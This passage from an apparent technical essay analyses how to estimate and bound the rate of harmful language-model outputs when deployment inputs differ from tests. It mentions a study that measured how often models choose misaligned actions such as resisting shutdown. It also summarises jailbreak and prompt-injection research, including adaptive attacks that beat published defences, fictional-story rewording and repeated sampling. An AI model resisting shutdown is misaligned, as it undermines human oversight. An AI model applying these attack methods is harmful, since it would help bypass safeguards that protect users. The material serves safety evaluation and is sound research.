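### How selection raises the conditional risk

Let z be a hidden feature, and let harm(x, z) be the probability of a harmful output for an input with description x and hidden feature z. Suppose this probability is the same in evaluation and deployment, because the model, its software and the grader have not changed. Let p(z|x) and q(z|x) be the distributions of z among inputs with description x under P and Q. The conditional risk averages over z:

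m_P(x) = ∫ harm(x, z) p(z|x) dz and m_Q(x) = ∫ harm(x, z) q(z|x) dz.

Subtracting one from the other gives

m_Q(x) − m_P(x) = ∫ harm(x, z) [q(z|x) − p(z|x)] dz.

In the request example, z indicates whether a sensitive request uses the fictional-story wording, which leads to harm 20% of the time. If adversaries raise the share of sensitive requests with this wording from 5% to 50%, the conditional risk rises from 1% to 10%, an increase of 20% × (0.50 − 0.05) = 9 percentage points.

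An evaluator who compares only topic labels will not detect this. If sensitive requests stay at 1% of the total, the density ratio is exactly 1 for both types, but the deployment risk is still 0.11%, more than five times the 0.02% measured in the test.

A small group of attackers can have this effect. Suppose sensitive requests make up 5% of deployment, attackers always use the dangerous wording, and everyone else uses it 5% of the time. Attackers then need to send about 47% of sensitive requests, or only 2.4% of all requests.

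Let v(z|x) = q(z|x)/p(z|x) be the density ratio of the hidden feature. Its average over P is 1 for each x, so the change in conditional risk is a covariance:

m_Q(x) − m_P(x) = Cov_P(harm(x, z), v(z|x) | x).

When users' wording drifts for reasons unrelated to harm, this covariance is close to zero and can even be negative. Adversaries choose z because it leads to harm, which makes the covariance positive. A forecast that has stayed accurate through years of ordinary drift may therefore still fail against an attack.

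### The argument from the complete input

One could object that a fixed model never undergoes conditional shift. Let u be the complete input, meaning every token the model receives, including the system prompt, earlier messages and tool results. If the weights, sampling settings and grader are fixed, the probability of a harmful output is a function harm(u) that is the same under P and Q, so any change in the inputs is covariate shift. On this view, conditional shift appears only because the evaluator's description of the input left something out.

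This is correct, but it doesn't make R_Q easier to forecast, because the density ratio now has to cover everything in u. In the request example, adding the wording to the description raised the largest ratio from 5 to 50. B = 5 gives a limit on R_Q of 0.1%, which is too low because the true risk is 0.51%. B = 50 gives a valid limit of about 1%.

The larger ratio also means that reweighting needs more test results. Estimating R_Q with a standard error of 10% now takes about 960,000 of them, compared with 19,500 graded outputs from deployment. Only about 480 of the test requests would use the dangerous wording, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on the 96 or so that led to harm.

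Adding just one yes-or-no feature causes that problem. A complete input can be thousands of words long, so a sample of test inputs will probably share none with a sample from deployment. A classifier could then separate the two samples almost perfectly, and its odds would reveal little about the true ratio, which may have no upper limit.

Researchers in causal inference have a similar problem. In *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, Gui and Veitch (2022) consider how to measure the effect of a text's attributes, such as the effect of an email's politeness on how quickly it gets a reply. A fair comparison has to adjust for everything else in the email that affects the reply. But adjusting for the whole text is impossible because the text determines whether the email is polite. Given the text, the probability of politeness is 0 or 1, so polite and rude emails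 don't overlap.

Their solution is to learn a summary of the text that keeps information relevant to the outcome and drops what only predicts the attribute. This gave much better estimates than predicting the outcome from the whole text, which produced confidence intervals that almost never contained the true value. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a related summary, the prognostic score, which contains everything in the covariates that predicts the outcome. They note that overlap in this score is often a weaker requirement than overlap in all the covariates.

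For estimating a harm rate, the ideal summary of an input u is its harm probability, harm(u), since two inputs with the same harm probability contribute equally to R_Q. Grouping inputs by harm(u) can't increase the largest density ratio, because a group's ratio is an average of its members' ratios. If deployment users differ from testers only in their slang or the names they mention, grouping could bring every ratio close to 1.

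Grouping inputs by their chance of harm helps much less against an adversary, because the adversary selects inputs using the same information that the grouping has to preserve. Inputs with a 20% chance of harm are 50 times as common in deployment as in the test, and grouping them together leaves that ratio at 50. The evaluator also doesn't know harm(u), the chance that input u produces a harmful output, and would have to learn it from the few harmful outputs in the test.

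### The trade-off between detail and overlap

The chain rule for KL divergence shows what each extra feature costs:

KL(Q(x, z) ‖ P(x, z)) = KL(Q(x) ‖ P(x)) + E_Q[KL(Q(z|x) ‖ P(z|x))].

The left side is the divergence when the evaluator records both x and z. The right side is the sum of the divergence for x alone and the average extra divergence from z. Neither term can be negative, so recording more detail never reduces the divergence between the two distributions.

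In the request example, the KL divergence is 0.041 for the request type alone and 0.083 when the wording is included. Including the wording raises the largest density ratio from 5 to 50, but the divergence only about doubles because just 2.5% of deployment requests use the dangerous wording. A small KL divergence is therefore weak evidence of safety when harm is concentrated in rare inputs.

The chain rule splits the divergence into one term per feature. The divergence is the average of log w over deployment inputs, so if the density ratio w is at most B, the terms sum to at most log B. For B = 50 and 1,000 features, this limit is 3.9 in total, or an average of about 0.004 per feature. D'Amour and colleagues use a slightly tighter version of this limit to show that, under strict overlap, the average new information per feature must shrink towards zero as features are added.

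This limit is hard to satisfy for text. If each token adds only 0.01 to the divergence, a 3,000-token input has a divergence of 30. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's exponential rule, reweighting would then need about 10 trillion samples.

An evaluator could also drop the inputs that have no close match in the other sample, which statisticians call trimming. D'Amour and colleagues derive a limit on how much data can remain. Suppose the evaluator pools equal numbers of test and deployment inputs and keeps only those with at least a 10% chance of coming from each source, which means a density ratio between 1/9 and 9. Even the best classifier for telling the two sources apart must be wrong at least 10% of the time on these inputs, so their share of the pool is at most ten times its error rate on the whole pool.

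The GPT-5.2 judge in OpenAI's study had an average error of about 3.2% on real conversations and traditional tests, so at most 32% of the pooled records could be kept. The resulting estimate would apply only to inputs that resemble both tests and real traffic, and an attacker has no reason to use only such inputs.

### An attacker who chooses among k draws

Sometimes a limit on the attacker's effort can replace an estimate of the density ratio. Suppose the attacker draws k complete inputs independently from P, picks one by any rule, and sends it to the model. For any set A of inputs, the chosen input can only be in A if at least one of the k draws is. Therefore

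Q(A) ≤ 1 − (1 − P(A))^k ≤ k P(A).

The second inequality holds because the probability that at least one of k events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Since Q(A) ≤ k P(A) for every set A, the density ratio is at most k. The draws are complete inputs, so harm(u) is the same under P and Q, and

R_Q = E_P[w(u) harm(u)] ≤ k R_P.

The bound covers all hidden features because the attacker's draws already include them. It also holds for an attacker who knows exactly how the model will respond to each draw. To compute the bound, the evaluator needs to know only R_P and k.

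AI developers use the same kind of selection to improve a model's answers. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and a scoring program picks the best. An answer with probability p appears at least once among the n with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses this probability divided by p to bound the KL divergence. The proof above contains the same ratio, which never exceeds n.

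*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the exact density ratio as n F^(n−1) if no scores tie, where F is the share of answers that score no higher. The ratio reaches n only for the highest-scoring answers. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives log n − (n − 1)/n as an upper limit on the KL divergence. This limit is about 2.9 for n = 50.

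#### Fifty draws in the request example

The test risk is about 0.02%, so an attacker with 50 draws from P can raise the risk to at most 50 times that, or about 1%. The strongest such attacker picks a request with the dangerous wording whenever one turns up. This happens in about 2.5% of attempts, so the risk is 0.50%. The 1% limit is about twice this risk because half of the test risk comes from ordinary requests, and extra draws don't make those more dangerous.

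| Draws from P | Highest risk the attacker can reach | Limit, k R_P |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 0.11% | 0.20% |
| 50 | 0.50% | 1.0% |
| 500 | 4.4% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 18% | 99.5% |

With unlimited draws, the risk approaches 20%, the harm probability of the most dangerous requests.

Real attackers know what topic they want, so they wouldn't draw ordinary requests. Applying the same proof within a topic gives m_Q(x) ≤ k m_P(x). An attacker who draws only sensitive requests needs about 14 draws to find the dangerous wording half the time, which raises the conditional risk to 10%. Reaching the same risk by drawing from all of P would take about 1,400 draws. An evaluator who counts an attacker's attempts therefore has to decide which distribution those attempts come from.

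The number of tests has to grow in proportion to k, as with any cap on the density ratio. With k = 50, keeping the limit below 1% takes about 15,000 tests without a harmful output.

#### What a cap on the density ratio assumes about attackers

Smoothed analysis provides a partial converse. It studies how algorithms perform when an adversary can't put all the probability on one bad input. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) considers adversaries whose input density is at most 1/σ times that of a uniform distribution. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) uses the same setting and notes that its own results extend to any known base distribution. If P is the base distribution, the condition is the cap w ≤ B, with B = 1/σ.

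Haghtalab and colleagues compare t inputs from such an adversary with k independent draws from the base distribution for each input. They show how to generate both together so that the probability that any of the adversary's inputs is missing from the draws is at most t(1 − σ)^k. For B = 50 and a single input, 228 draws reduce this bound to 1%. For 1,000 inputs, the same bound requires 570 draws per input.

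An evaluator who sets the cap at B = 50 assumes that attackers can do little better than pick from a few hundred typical test inputs. That assumption may be reasonable for someone trying prompts copied from a website, but probably not for a skilled attacker.

### When attackers do more than choose

The bound k R_P fails if an attacker writes inputs that P doesn't contain. If every test request is in English and the attacker uses another language, the density ratio is infinite, and no value of k gives a valid bound.

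Feedback can also cause a failure, although not always. The result from Haghtalab and colleagues covers adversaries who react to everything that has happened so far, as long as each new input respects the cap. Feedback can cause a failure when it lets an attacker build an input piece by piece. Suppose harm requires ten features together, and each one appears independently in 10% of test inputs. Only one input in 10 billion has all ten, so 20 independent draws have about a 2-in-a-billion chance of finding one. But if the model's replies reveal whether each feature helps, an attacker could try 20 candidate features one at a time and combine the ten that work into a harmful input.

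Attackers can also respond to a defence. Suppose the developer blocks the dangerous wording in the request example. The harm rate for sensitive requests in the test drops to zero, R_P falls to about 0.01%, and the limit for 50 draws falls to 0.5%. If attackers then find a new wording that was not in the test, with the same 20% harm probability, and use it in every sensitive request, R_Q will be about 1%, twice the limit, even though the developer measured R_P correctly.

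#### Fixed and adaptive attacks on twelve defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model to break its developer's rules, while in a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Most of the papers that introduced the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

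A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that changed the model's prompt, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a third defence, which trained the model on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive search.

An adaptive attacker gets many attempts at each task, so part of this gap comes from repetition. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is about 40%, and reaching 95% takes about 300 attempts. With enough attempts, repetition alone could therefore explain the increase from 1% to 95%.

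Two other results do point to adaptation. One defence relied on attackers not knowing about a hidden check. A search without information about the defence succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for a search with information about how it worked. In a separate comparison, the fixed attacks failed in every scenario, while human attackers succeeded in all of them. When the measured rate is zero, k R_P is zero for any k, so the fixed attacks gave no indication of the risk from human attackers.

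These rates don't estimate R_Q for any real product. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in some cases, a detector's confidence scores. They wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard that was or how often anyone would try. They also point out that detectors can still stop unsophisticated attackers, who may be a large share of those a product faces.

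### Average risk, risk by budget and worst case

An evaluator can report the average risk under a stated distribution, the risk as a function of the attacker's budget, or the risk from the strongest attacker. In the request example, the same model could have a risk of 0.02% under the test distribution, 0.50% against an attacker with 50 draws from P, and 20% against an attacker with no limit.

#### Average risk over specified conversations

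Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, estimate an average risk for whole conversations. Their framework, C3LLM, has five steps.

1. Take a harmful goal from a public benchmark and use language models to write related but less harmful questions, then keep 100 of them.
2. Link pairs of questions whose meanings are similar but not almost identical.
3. Choose a rule for picking a sequence of questions. The rule defines a probability distribution over conversations.
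4. Draw 50 conversations, run them on the model, and have GPT-4o judge whether any reply reveals the harmful information.
5. Calculate a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a catastrophic reply.

The adversary selects questions using one of four rules. "Random" picks questions regardless of how they are linked and adds a known jailbreak text to about 20% of them. "Linked" follows a path of related questions. "Harmful ending" also follows such a path but makes the last question close to the harmful goal. "Adaptive" tends to move closer to the goal after the model answers and further away after it refuses.

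The table shows results for 40 cybercrime goals. Each entry gives the median lower and upper limits across the goals.

| Model | Random | Linked | Harmful ending | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 12.3–37.1% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 22.9–50.8% | 30.9–59.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 26.4–54.8% | 43.2–71.8% | 39.3–68.2% |
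| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 40.3–69.1% | 53.3–80.5% | 56.5–83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 47.2–75.3% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |

These models are old, but the differences between columns are still informative. For Claude Sonnet 4, the interval rises from 2.8–20.5% to 19.5–46.7% when the rule changes, even though both rules draw on the same questions. An evaluator who described each conversation only by its topic would call this conditional shift.

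No selection rule is the most dangerous for every model. DeepSeek-R1 did worst under random selection, even though a plain-language summary of the work, *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, presents random, linked and adaptive selection as increasing levels of adversarial capability. The jailbreak text probably explains this. Only random selection used it, and Wang and colleagues found that adding it more often generally raised the risk for the less safe models.

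They also compared their results with fixed tests. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the lower limit was more than 5 percentage points above the harm rate for single questions in 157 of 160 combinations of goal and rule. It exceeded the rate for fixed five-question conversations by that much in only 22. So most of the clear underestimation came from testing questions in isolation. However, with only 50 conversations per combination, the intervals are too wide to detect smaller gaps.

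The guarantee is also weak for the models that appear safest. Even when none of the 50 conversations is catastrophic, the upper limit is 7.1%, so Nova Premier could not have scored any better. Showing that the risk is below 0.1% with the same method would take about 3,700 harmless conversations per combination. The interval doesn't account for mistakes by GPT-4o. It also doesn't apply to an attacker who asks a question outside the chosen 100, since even the adaptive rule only changes which of these questions come next.

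#### Whether a worst case is a useful measure

Wang and colleagues reject the worst case as a way to compare models, because a long enough search will find a catastrophic conversation for any of them. Nasr and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, arguing that a defence should be judged by how well it holds up against the strongest possible attacker.

The first objection is convincing if the worst case only measures whether an adversary can ever succeed, since the answer would be yes for every model. A success rate under strong attack is more informative, but it doesn't rank the defences fairly here because Nasr and colleagues followed a different test procedure for each one. Their results are most useful for deciding whether to rely on a defence alone when a single successful attack would be very serious. The results are far too pessimistic for predicting how much harm ordinary use will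 cause.

#### Reporting risk by budget

A curve of risk against budget is more informative than either extreme, but the evaluator has to define the budget. Image researchers often limit how much an attacker can alter a picture. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) points out that text has no natural equivalent, and instead records queries, time and computation. It also separates the effort spent finding a prompt from that spent sampling outputs, since some attacks need a lot of one and little of the other.

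The choice of budget can change an evaluation's conclusion. In *Fair ASR* (2026), one attack reached its maximum success rate after a few queries to the model while others improved gradually, and the ranking of attacks could reverse depending on the budget. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found a similar problem when testing a defence for a text-retrieval model. The defence seemed to reduce successful attacks much more with a small search budget than with one that allowed up to 16 times as many candidate texts.

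Another option is to report how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes this because two attackers with similar success on one attempt can need very different numbers of attempts to reach, say, 90%. In the request example, reaching a 10% risk takes about 1,400 draws from P, or 14 from sensitive requests.

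*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends fixing the budgets before the test so that nobody can pick a favorable point on the curve afterwards. It also warns that the curve depends on the attack method and the grader as well as the model. A better attack would produce a higher curve for the same model, so evaluators can't treat the curve as an upper limit on what attackers will achieve.

The grader's accuracy matters more when attackers search for outputs that it flags, because the search will also find harmless outputs flagged by mistake. With the error rates in the first section's grader example, a search that stops at the first flagged output will stop at a harmless one about 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

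## Forecasting rare harms across many queries and repeated attempts

Some harms are too rare to show up in any test of practical size, even one that replays real conversations. A model that answers billions of queries can still cause them, and a user who repeats a request has more chances to get a harmful response.

### Why a small test misses the worst queries

Suppose one query in 100,000 leads to harm half the time, and all other queries are safe. A test of 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of including a dangerous one. A million deployment queries will include about ten, and about five of those will lead to harm. The test can therefore miss harms that occur in deployment even if P and Q are identical.

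If the test produces no harmful outputs, R_P is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, which still allows up to 3,000 harmful outputs per million. With one answer per query, the evaluator can't distinguish this model from one that has a 0.0005% chance of harm on every query, because both have the same average risk. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to estimate the harm probability of each query separately.

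### Extrapolating from the most dangerous test queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these separate probabilities to forecast the harm probability of the worst query in a much larger deployment. Let p be the harm probability of a complete input, written harm(u) in the previous section, and let t(n) be the value of p that one query in n reaches or exceeds. The method has four steps.

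1. Draw test queries from P and estimate p for each.
2. Convert each p into a score, s = −log(−log p), which rises with p and has no upper limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(s) = a s + b, where S(s) is the share of queries that score above s. The slope a is negative.
4. Set S(s) to 1/n, which gives s = −(log n + b)/a, and convert this score back into a probability to get t(n).

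So −log t(n) is proportional to n^(1/a), which shrinks as n grows. Suppose the top 1% of test queries have a harm probability of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% have at least one in 10,000. Then −log t(n) shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in n, so the forecast harm probability is about 0.2% for the top query in 10,000, 1.7% for the top one in 100,000 and 6.5% for the top one in a million.

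The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the largest values from many distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern here is the Gumbel distribution. They justify this by analogy with how a model's training error falls as training grows, so the main support for the assumption has to come from how accurate the forecasts are.

#### Forecasts against simulated deployments

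For the main experiments, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. The researchers split these queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 to simulate deployment. They compared the tail fit with a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. In another experiment, they varied the system prompt and measured how often the model chose a misaligned action, such as resisting shutdown, in multiple-choice questions.

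The table converts their mean logarithmic errors into factors, so a value of 10 means forecasts were typically ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Tail fit | Normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a fixed harmful sentence | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries for which a key word's probability passes a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance that the fixed sentence appears at least once | 19 | 330 |
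| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Share of system prompts that cause a misaligned choice | 11 | 12,500 |

The tail fit is more accurate than the normal fit, but its typical error, a factor of 47, is still large. Much of that error comes from a minority of very bad forecasts, since 72% of the tail fit's forecasts were within a factor of 10. Its forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal fit, so it errs more often on the cautious side.

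Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed sentence, which the researchers could calculate without sampling any answers. A model can give the same dangerous information in many other words, so this probability understates the risk. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 or 500 answers per query and counted those that contained a key word. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of 1.5, compared with 3 for reusing the highest probability in the test. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the simulated deployment, the forecast exceeded 50% in 75% of cases, though this figure doesn't count false alarms.

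The queries in all these deployments came from the same pool as the test queries, so the experiments measure only the error from extrapolation. Jones and colleagues say they did not study distribution shift. They hope past queries will represent future ones for many risks, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model.

### Repeated attempts at one query

If a user submits the same input k times and keeps any harmful answer, the probability of getting one is

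1 − (1 − p)^k.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that the user recognises a harmful answer. If the user picks an answer for reasons unrelated to harm, the chance that it is harmful is still p.

When a user samples k answers to the same input and keeps a harmful one if any appears, the kept answer has a different distribution from a single random answer, even though the input and the model haven't changed. Recording the complete input can't remove this conditional shift, so the evaluator also has to know k.

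The evaluator also needs to know how p varies between queries. The table shows three calculations of the risk in the request example under the test mix. The first gives every query the average risk, 0.02%. The second uses separate risks for ordinary and sensitive requests. The third also separates out sensitive requests that use the fictional-story wording, which leads to harm 20% of the time.

| Attempts per query | Average risk for all | Risk by type | Risk by type and wording |
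|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 0.20% | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 10% | 9.5% |

The third calculation is correct. After 100 attempts, almost every request with the dangerous wording has already produced harm, so further attempts on those requests add almost nothing to the risk. Because 1 − (1 − p)^k levels off as p rises, using an average p gives an upper bound on the risk, but here that bound is about twice the true value.

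*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that the grader's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If a grader flags one in a thousand harmless answers as harmful, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one of 100 harmless answers 9.5% of the time. In the request example, the measured risk after 100 attempts would be about 10% instead of 1%.

#### Predicting many attempts from few

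An evaluator who wants to know the risk after 1,000 attempts may be able to run only 100 per query. If p is estimated separately for each query, a query with no harmful answers in 100 attempts gets an estimate of zero, and the formula then gives a risk of zero for any number of attempts.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* instead assumes that p varies between queries according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. If A_k is the share of queries with at least one success in k attempts, then for large k

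A_k ≈ 1 − C k^(−α),

where C is a constant and α describes how many queries have a p close to zero. The smaller α is, the more such queries there are and the more slowly A_k rises. The evaluator estimates α from n attempts per query and extrapolates to N attempts with

A_N = 1 − (1 − A_n)(n/N)^α.

If 60% of queries succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84%.

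The paper tests this on 159 harmful queries, with three kinds of attack, two models and two graders. Forecasts for 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts per query, had a mean error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious approach. The obvious approach was too low in 11 of the 12 combinations of attack, model and grader, and exactly right in the other, where the attack succeeded on every query. The ranking of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini reversed by the fifteenth attempt.

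The chance that all k attempts at a single query fail falls exponentially, as (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success on one attempt. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how averaging these exponential curves across many queries can produce a power law. This happens if a small fraction of queries have extremely low success probabilities, because those queries dominate the average at large k.

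The evidence for the Beta distribution comes from attacks that succeeded on 72% to 100% of queries within 1,000 attempts, so it is limited evidence about rare harms. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied the method to a different attack and found a poor fit, because some queries succeeded on nearly every attempt and many others succeeded rarely or never.

### Estimating the probability of a rare output

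Fitting the tail requires accurate harm probabilities for individual queries, which can be far too small to measure by sampling answers. The average harm probability over a distribution of inputs can also be too small to measure this way. Wu and Hilton (2025) call this problem low probability estimation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*.

They studied models with one, two or four layers, and estimated how often inputs drawn from a specified distribution make the model choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). They used about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use computation equivalent to only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for random sampling to find most of the target tokens even once.

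They compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation. Importance sampling concentrates on inputs that make the target token more likely, then reweights the results to match the original distribution. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal values and calculates how often values from that distribution would produce the token, without having to find an input that does. One version splits the final internal values into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then pair every sample of one part with every sample of the other, so n samples give n² combinations.

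Importance sampling gave the best estimates overall, and activation extrapolation also beat random sampling. But importance sampling depends on finding an input that triggers the behaviour. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns each input into a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. Importance sampling could likewise give an estimate of zero for a harmful behaviour with a well-hidden trigger.

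Wu and Hilton were motivated partly by distribution shift, in which an input that is very rare in testing can become common in deployment. If R_P is one in a billion and no input is more than a million times as common in deployment, R_Q is at most 0.1%. Showing by random sampling that R_P is that low would take about three billion outputs, all harmless. However, some long texts may become far more than a million times as common, and Wu and Hilton's methods produce estimates, not guaranteed upper limits. They also studied only single-token outputs and inputs made of independently chosen tokens, which are far simpler than harmful conversations.

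#### Sampling answers from a less safe model

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling to full answers. They fix the input u and sample from a less safe version of the model, which gives harmful answers more often. Let f(o|u) be the tested model's probability of answer o, let g(o|u) be the less safe model's probability, and let y(o) equal 1 if the answer is harmful. Then

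harm(u) = E_g[(f(o|u)/g(o|u)) y(o)].

This ratio can be computed directly from the probabilities the two models assign to each answer, whereas the density ratio between test and deployment inputs has to be estimated. If the less safe model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time and the tested model gives it 0.001% of the time, each such answer gets a weight of 0.0001.

The researchers create the less safe model by weakening the internal signal associated with refusal. To keep the ratios from becoming too uneven, they can also mix its predictions with the tested model's or switch back to the tested model after the first few tokens. They choose among these settings using a tenth of the queries.

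On five small open models, 500 to 1,000 samples per query generally gave estimates close to those from 10,000 ordinary samples, which is the basis for the claim that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This evidence is convincing for probabilities of about one in 10,000 or more, but the paper also reports estimates as low as 5 in a trillion, which are too small to check with 10,000 samples. The comparison also leaves out queries for which the ordinary samples contained no harmful answers, where the method would be most useful. If the less safe model almost never gives a kind of harmful answer that the tested model does give, the estimate will usually be too low, with no sign of the problem in its standard error.

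#### How much single-answer tests miss

Angell and colleagues also generated one answer to each of 313 harmful queries by choosing the most likely token at every step, and then sampled 10,000 answers to each query. The table shows the share of queries with at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
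| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A query that leads to harm once in 10,000 answers counts fully in the second column but adds almost nothing to the average risk. The results show that single-answer tests greatly understate the risk from persistent users, but they don't show that these tests give the wrong average.

With 10,000 answers per query, even a very accurate grader could inflate the second column. A false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would flag 63% of safe queries at least once. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the grader's actual rate is lower, since a rate of 2 in 100,000 would produce that model's 17.9% even if none of its answers were harmful. Grader errors therefore can't explain most of the figure for Llama-3.1-8B, unless the grader makes more mistakes on that model's answers.

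#### Extrapolating from less safe models

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend a model with a less safe version of itself in varying proportions and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. They find that the logarithm of this rate falls roughly in a straight line as the blend approaches the original model, so they extend the line to estimate the original model's compliance rate.

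They tested this on Qwen 3 4B, using requests that the model never complied with in 100 attempts. The method predicted which of these requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many samples. It also beat importance sampling, but they drew the importance samples from a fixed, less safe model without tuning that model as Angell and colleagues did. The test measures how well the method ranks requests, so the estimated probabilities could all be too high or too low.

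### How the forecasts respond to each kind of shift

Under covariate shift, an estimate of harm(u) stays correct however common the input u becomes. The evaluator can therefore reweight these estimates instead of single harm labels, which removes the error from randomness in the model's answers. In the request example, estimating the deployment risk of 0.06% with a relative standard error of 10% would take about 141,000 test queries instead of 730,000. Sampling more answers can't reduce this number further, because the remaining error comes from how many dangerous queries happen to be in the test.

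A tail forecast can also allow for covariate shift if the evaluator can justify a cap B on the density ratio of complete inputs. The evaluator then extrapolates to Bn queries instead of n. At most one test query in Bn exceeds the level t(Bn), so under the cap at most one deployment query in n does. With B = 50, the earlier forecast for the top query in a million rises from 6.5% to about 25%. The adjustment does not protect against errors in the fitted line, and it requires extrapolating 50 times further.

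For repeated attempts, the fitted α is specific to the set of queries that the evaluator tested. The paper that proposes the Beta method warns that the method's forecasts may change if that set changes. An evaluator who knows p for each kind of request can recalculate the risk directly. If the share of sensitive requests rises from 1% to 5%, the risk after 100 attempts rises from 1.0% to 1.2%.

Conditional shift is harder to handle, and even simple rewording can cause it. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful queries. The estimated harm probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one query to Qwen2.5-7B, it was 0.02% in the original wording and 45% in the worst paraphrase. An evaluator who describes queries only by their meaning could therefore see a large conditional shift when users change their wording.

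The same paper reports accurate forecasts of the highest probability of harm among unseen paraphrases. However, it split the 7,725 paraphrases at random, with 30% for testing and 70% for the simulated deployment, so nearly every original query would have had paraphrases in both groups. Holding out all the paraphrases of some queries would have been a harder test, and closer to a deployment where users bring new requests.

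If the software around the model changes, harm(u) itself can change, and all of these methods will still give forecasts for the old system. An evaluator can prepare for some of these changes by including them in the test distribution. In their experiment on misaligned actions, Jones and colleagues varied the system prompt 100,000 times, so their forecasts allow for new prompts of the same kind, but not for a new tool that could make every one of those prompts more dangerous.

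## Worst-case bounds when the conditional distribution may change

An evaluator who can't rule out conditional shift can assume a limit on its size and calculate the highest risk that limit allows. Ai and Ren apply this worst-case assumption only to the conditional shift. They correct for the covariate shift by reweighting the test data, since that shift can be estimated from unlabelled deployment inputs. They developed the method for prediction intervals, but it also gives an upper bound on a harm rate.

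### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's single prediction into a range that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability. Suppose a model predicts a number μ(x), and define an example's score as the absolute error, |y − μ(x)|. The evaluator computes this score on labelled examples that the model did not see in training. If a new example comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any rank among all the scores. With 99 labelled examples, the new score therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than t, the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. The interval from μ(x) − t to μ(x) + t then contains the outcome with probability 90%.

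This works for any model, although a bad model produces wide intervals. The 90% coverage is an average over all inputs, so the interval can miss more often on a rare type of input.

Under covariate shift, the ranks are no longer equally likely, and the method replaces the ordinary quantile with a weighted one. For a new input x, labelled example i gets the weight

w(x_i)/(w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x)).

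The remaining weight belongs to the new example, whose unknown score counts as infinite. The threshold t is now the smallest value for which the scores up to t carry at least 90% of the total weight. If the new example's weight is above 10%, no finite threshold can reach 90%, so the interval is infinite.

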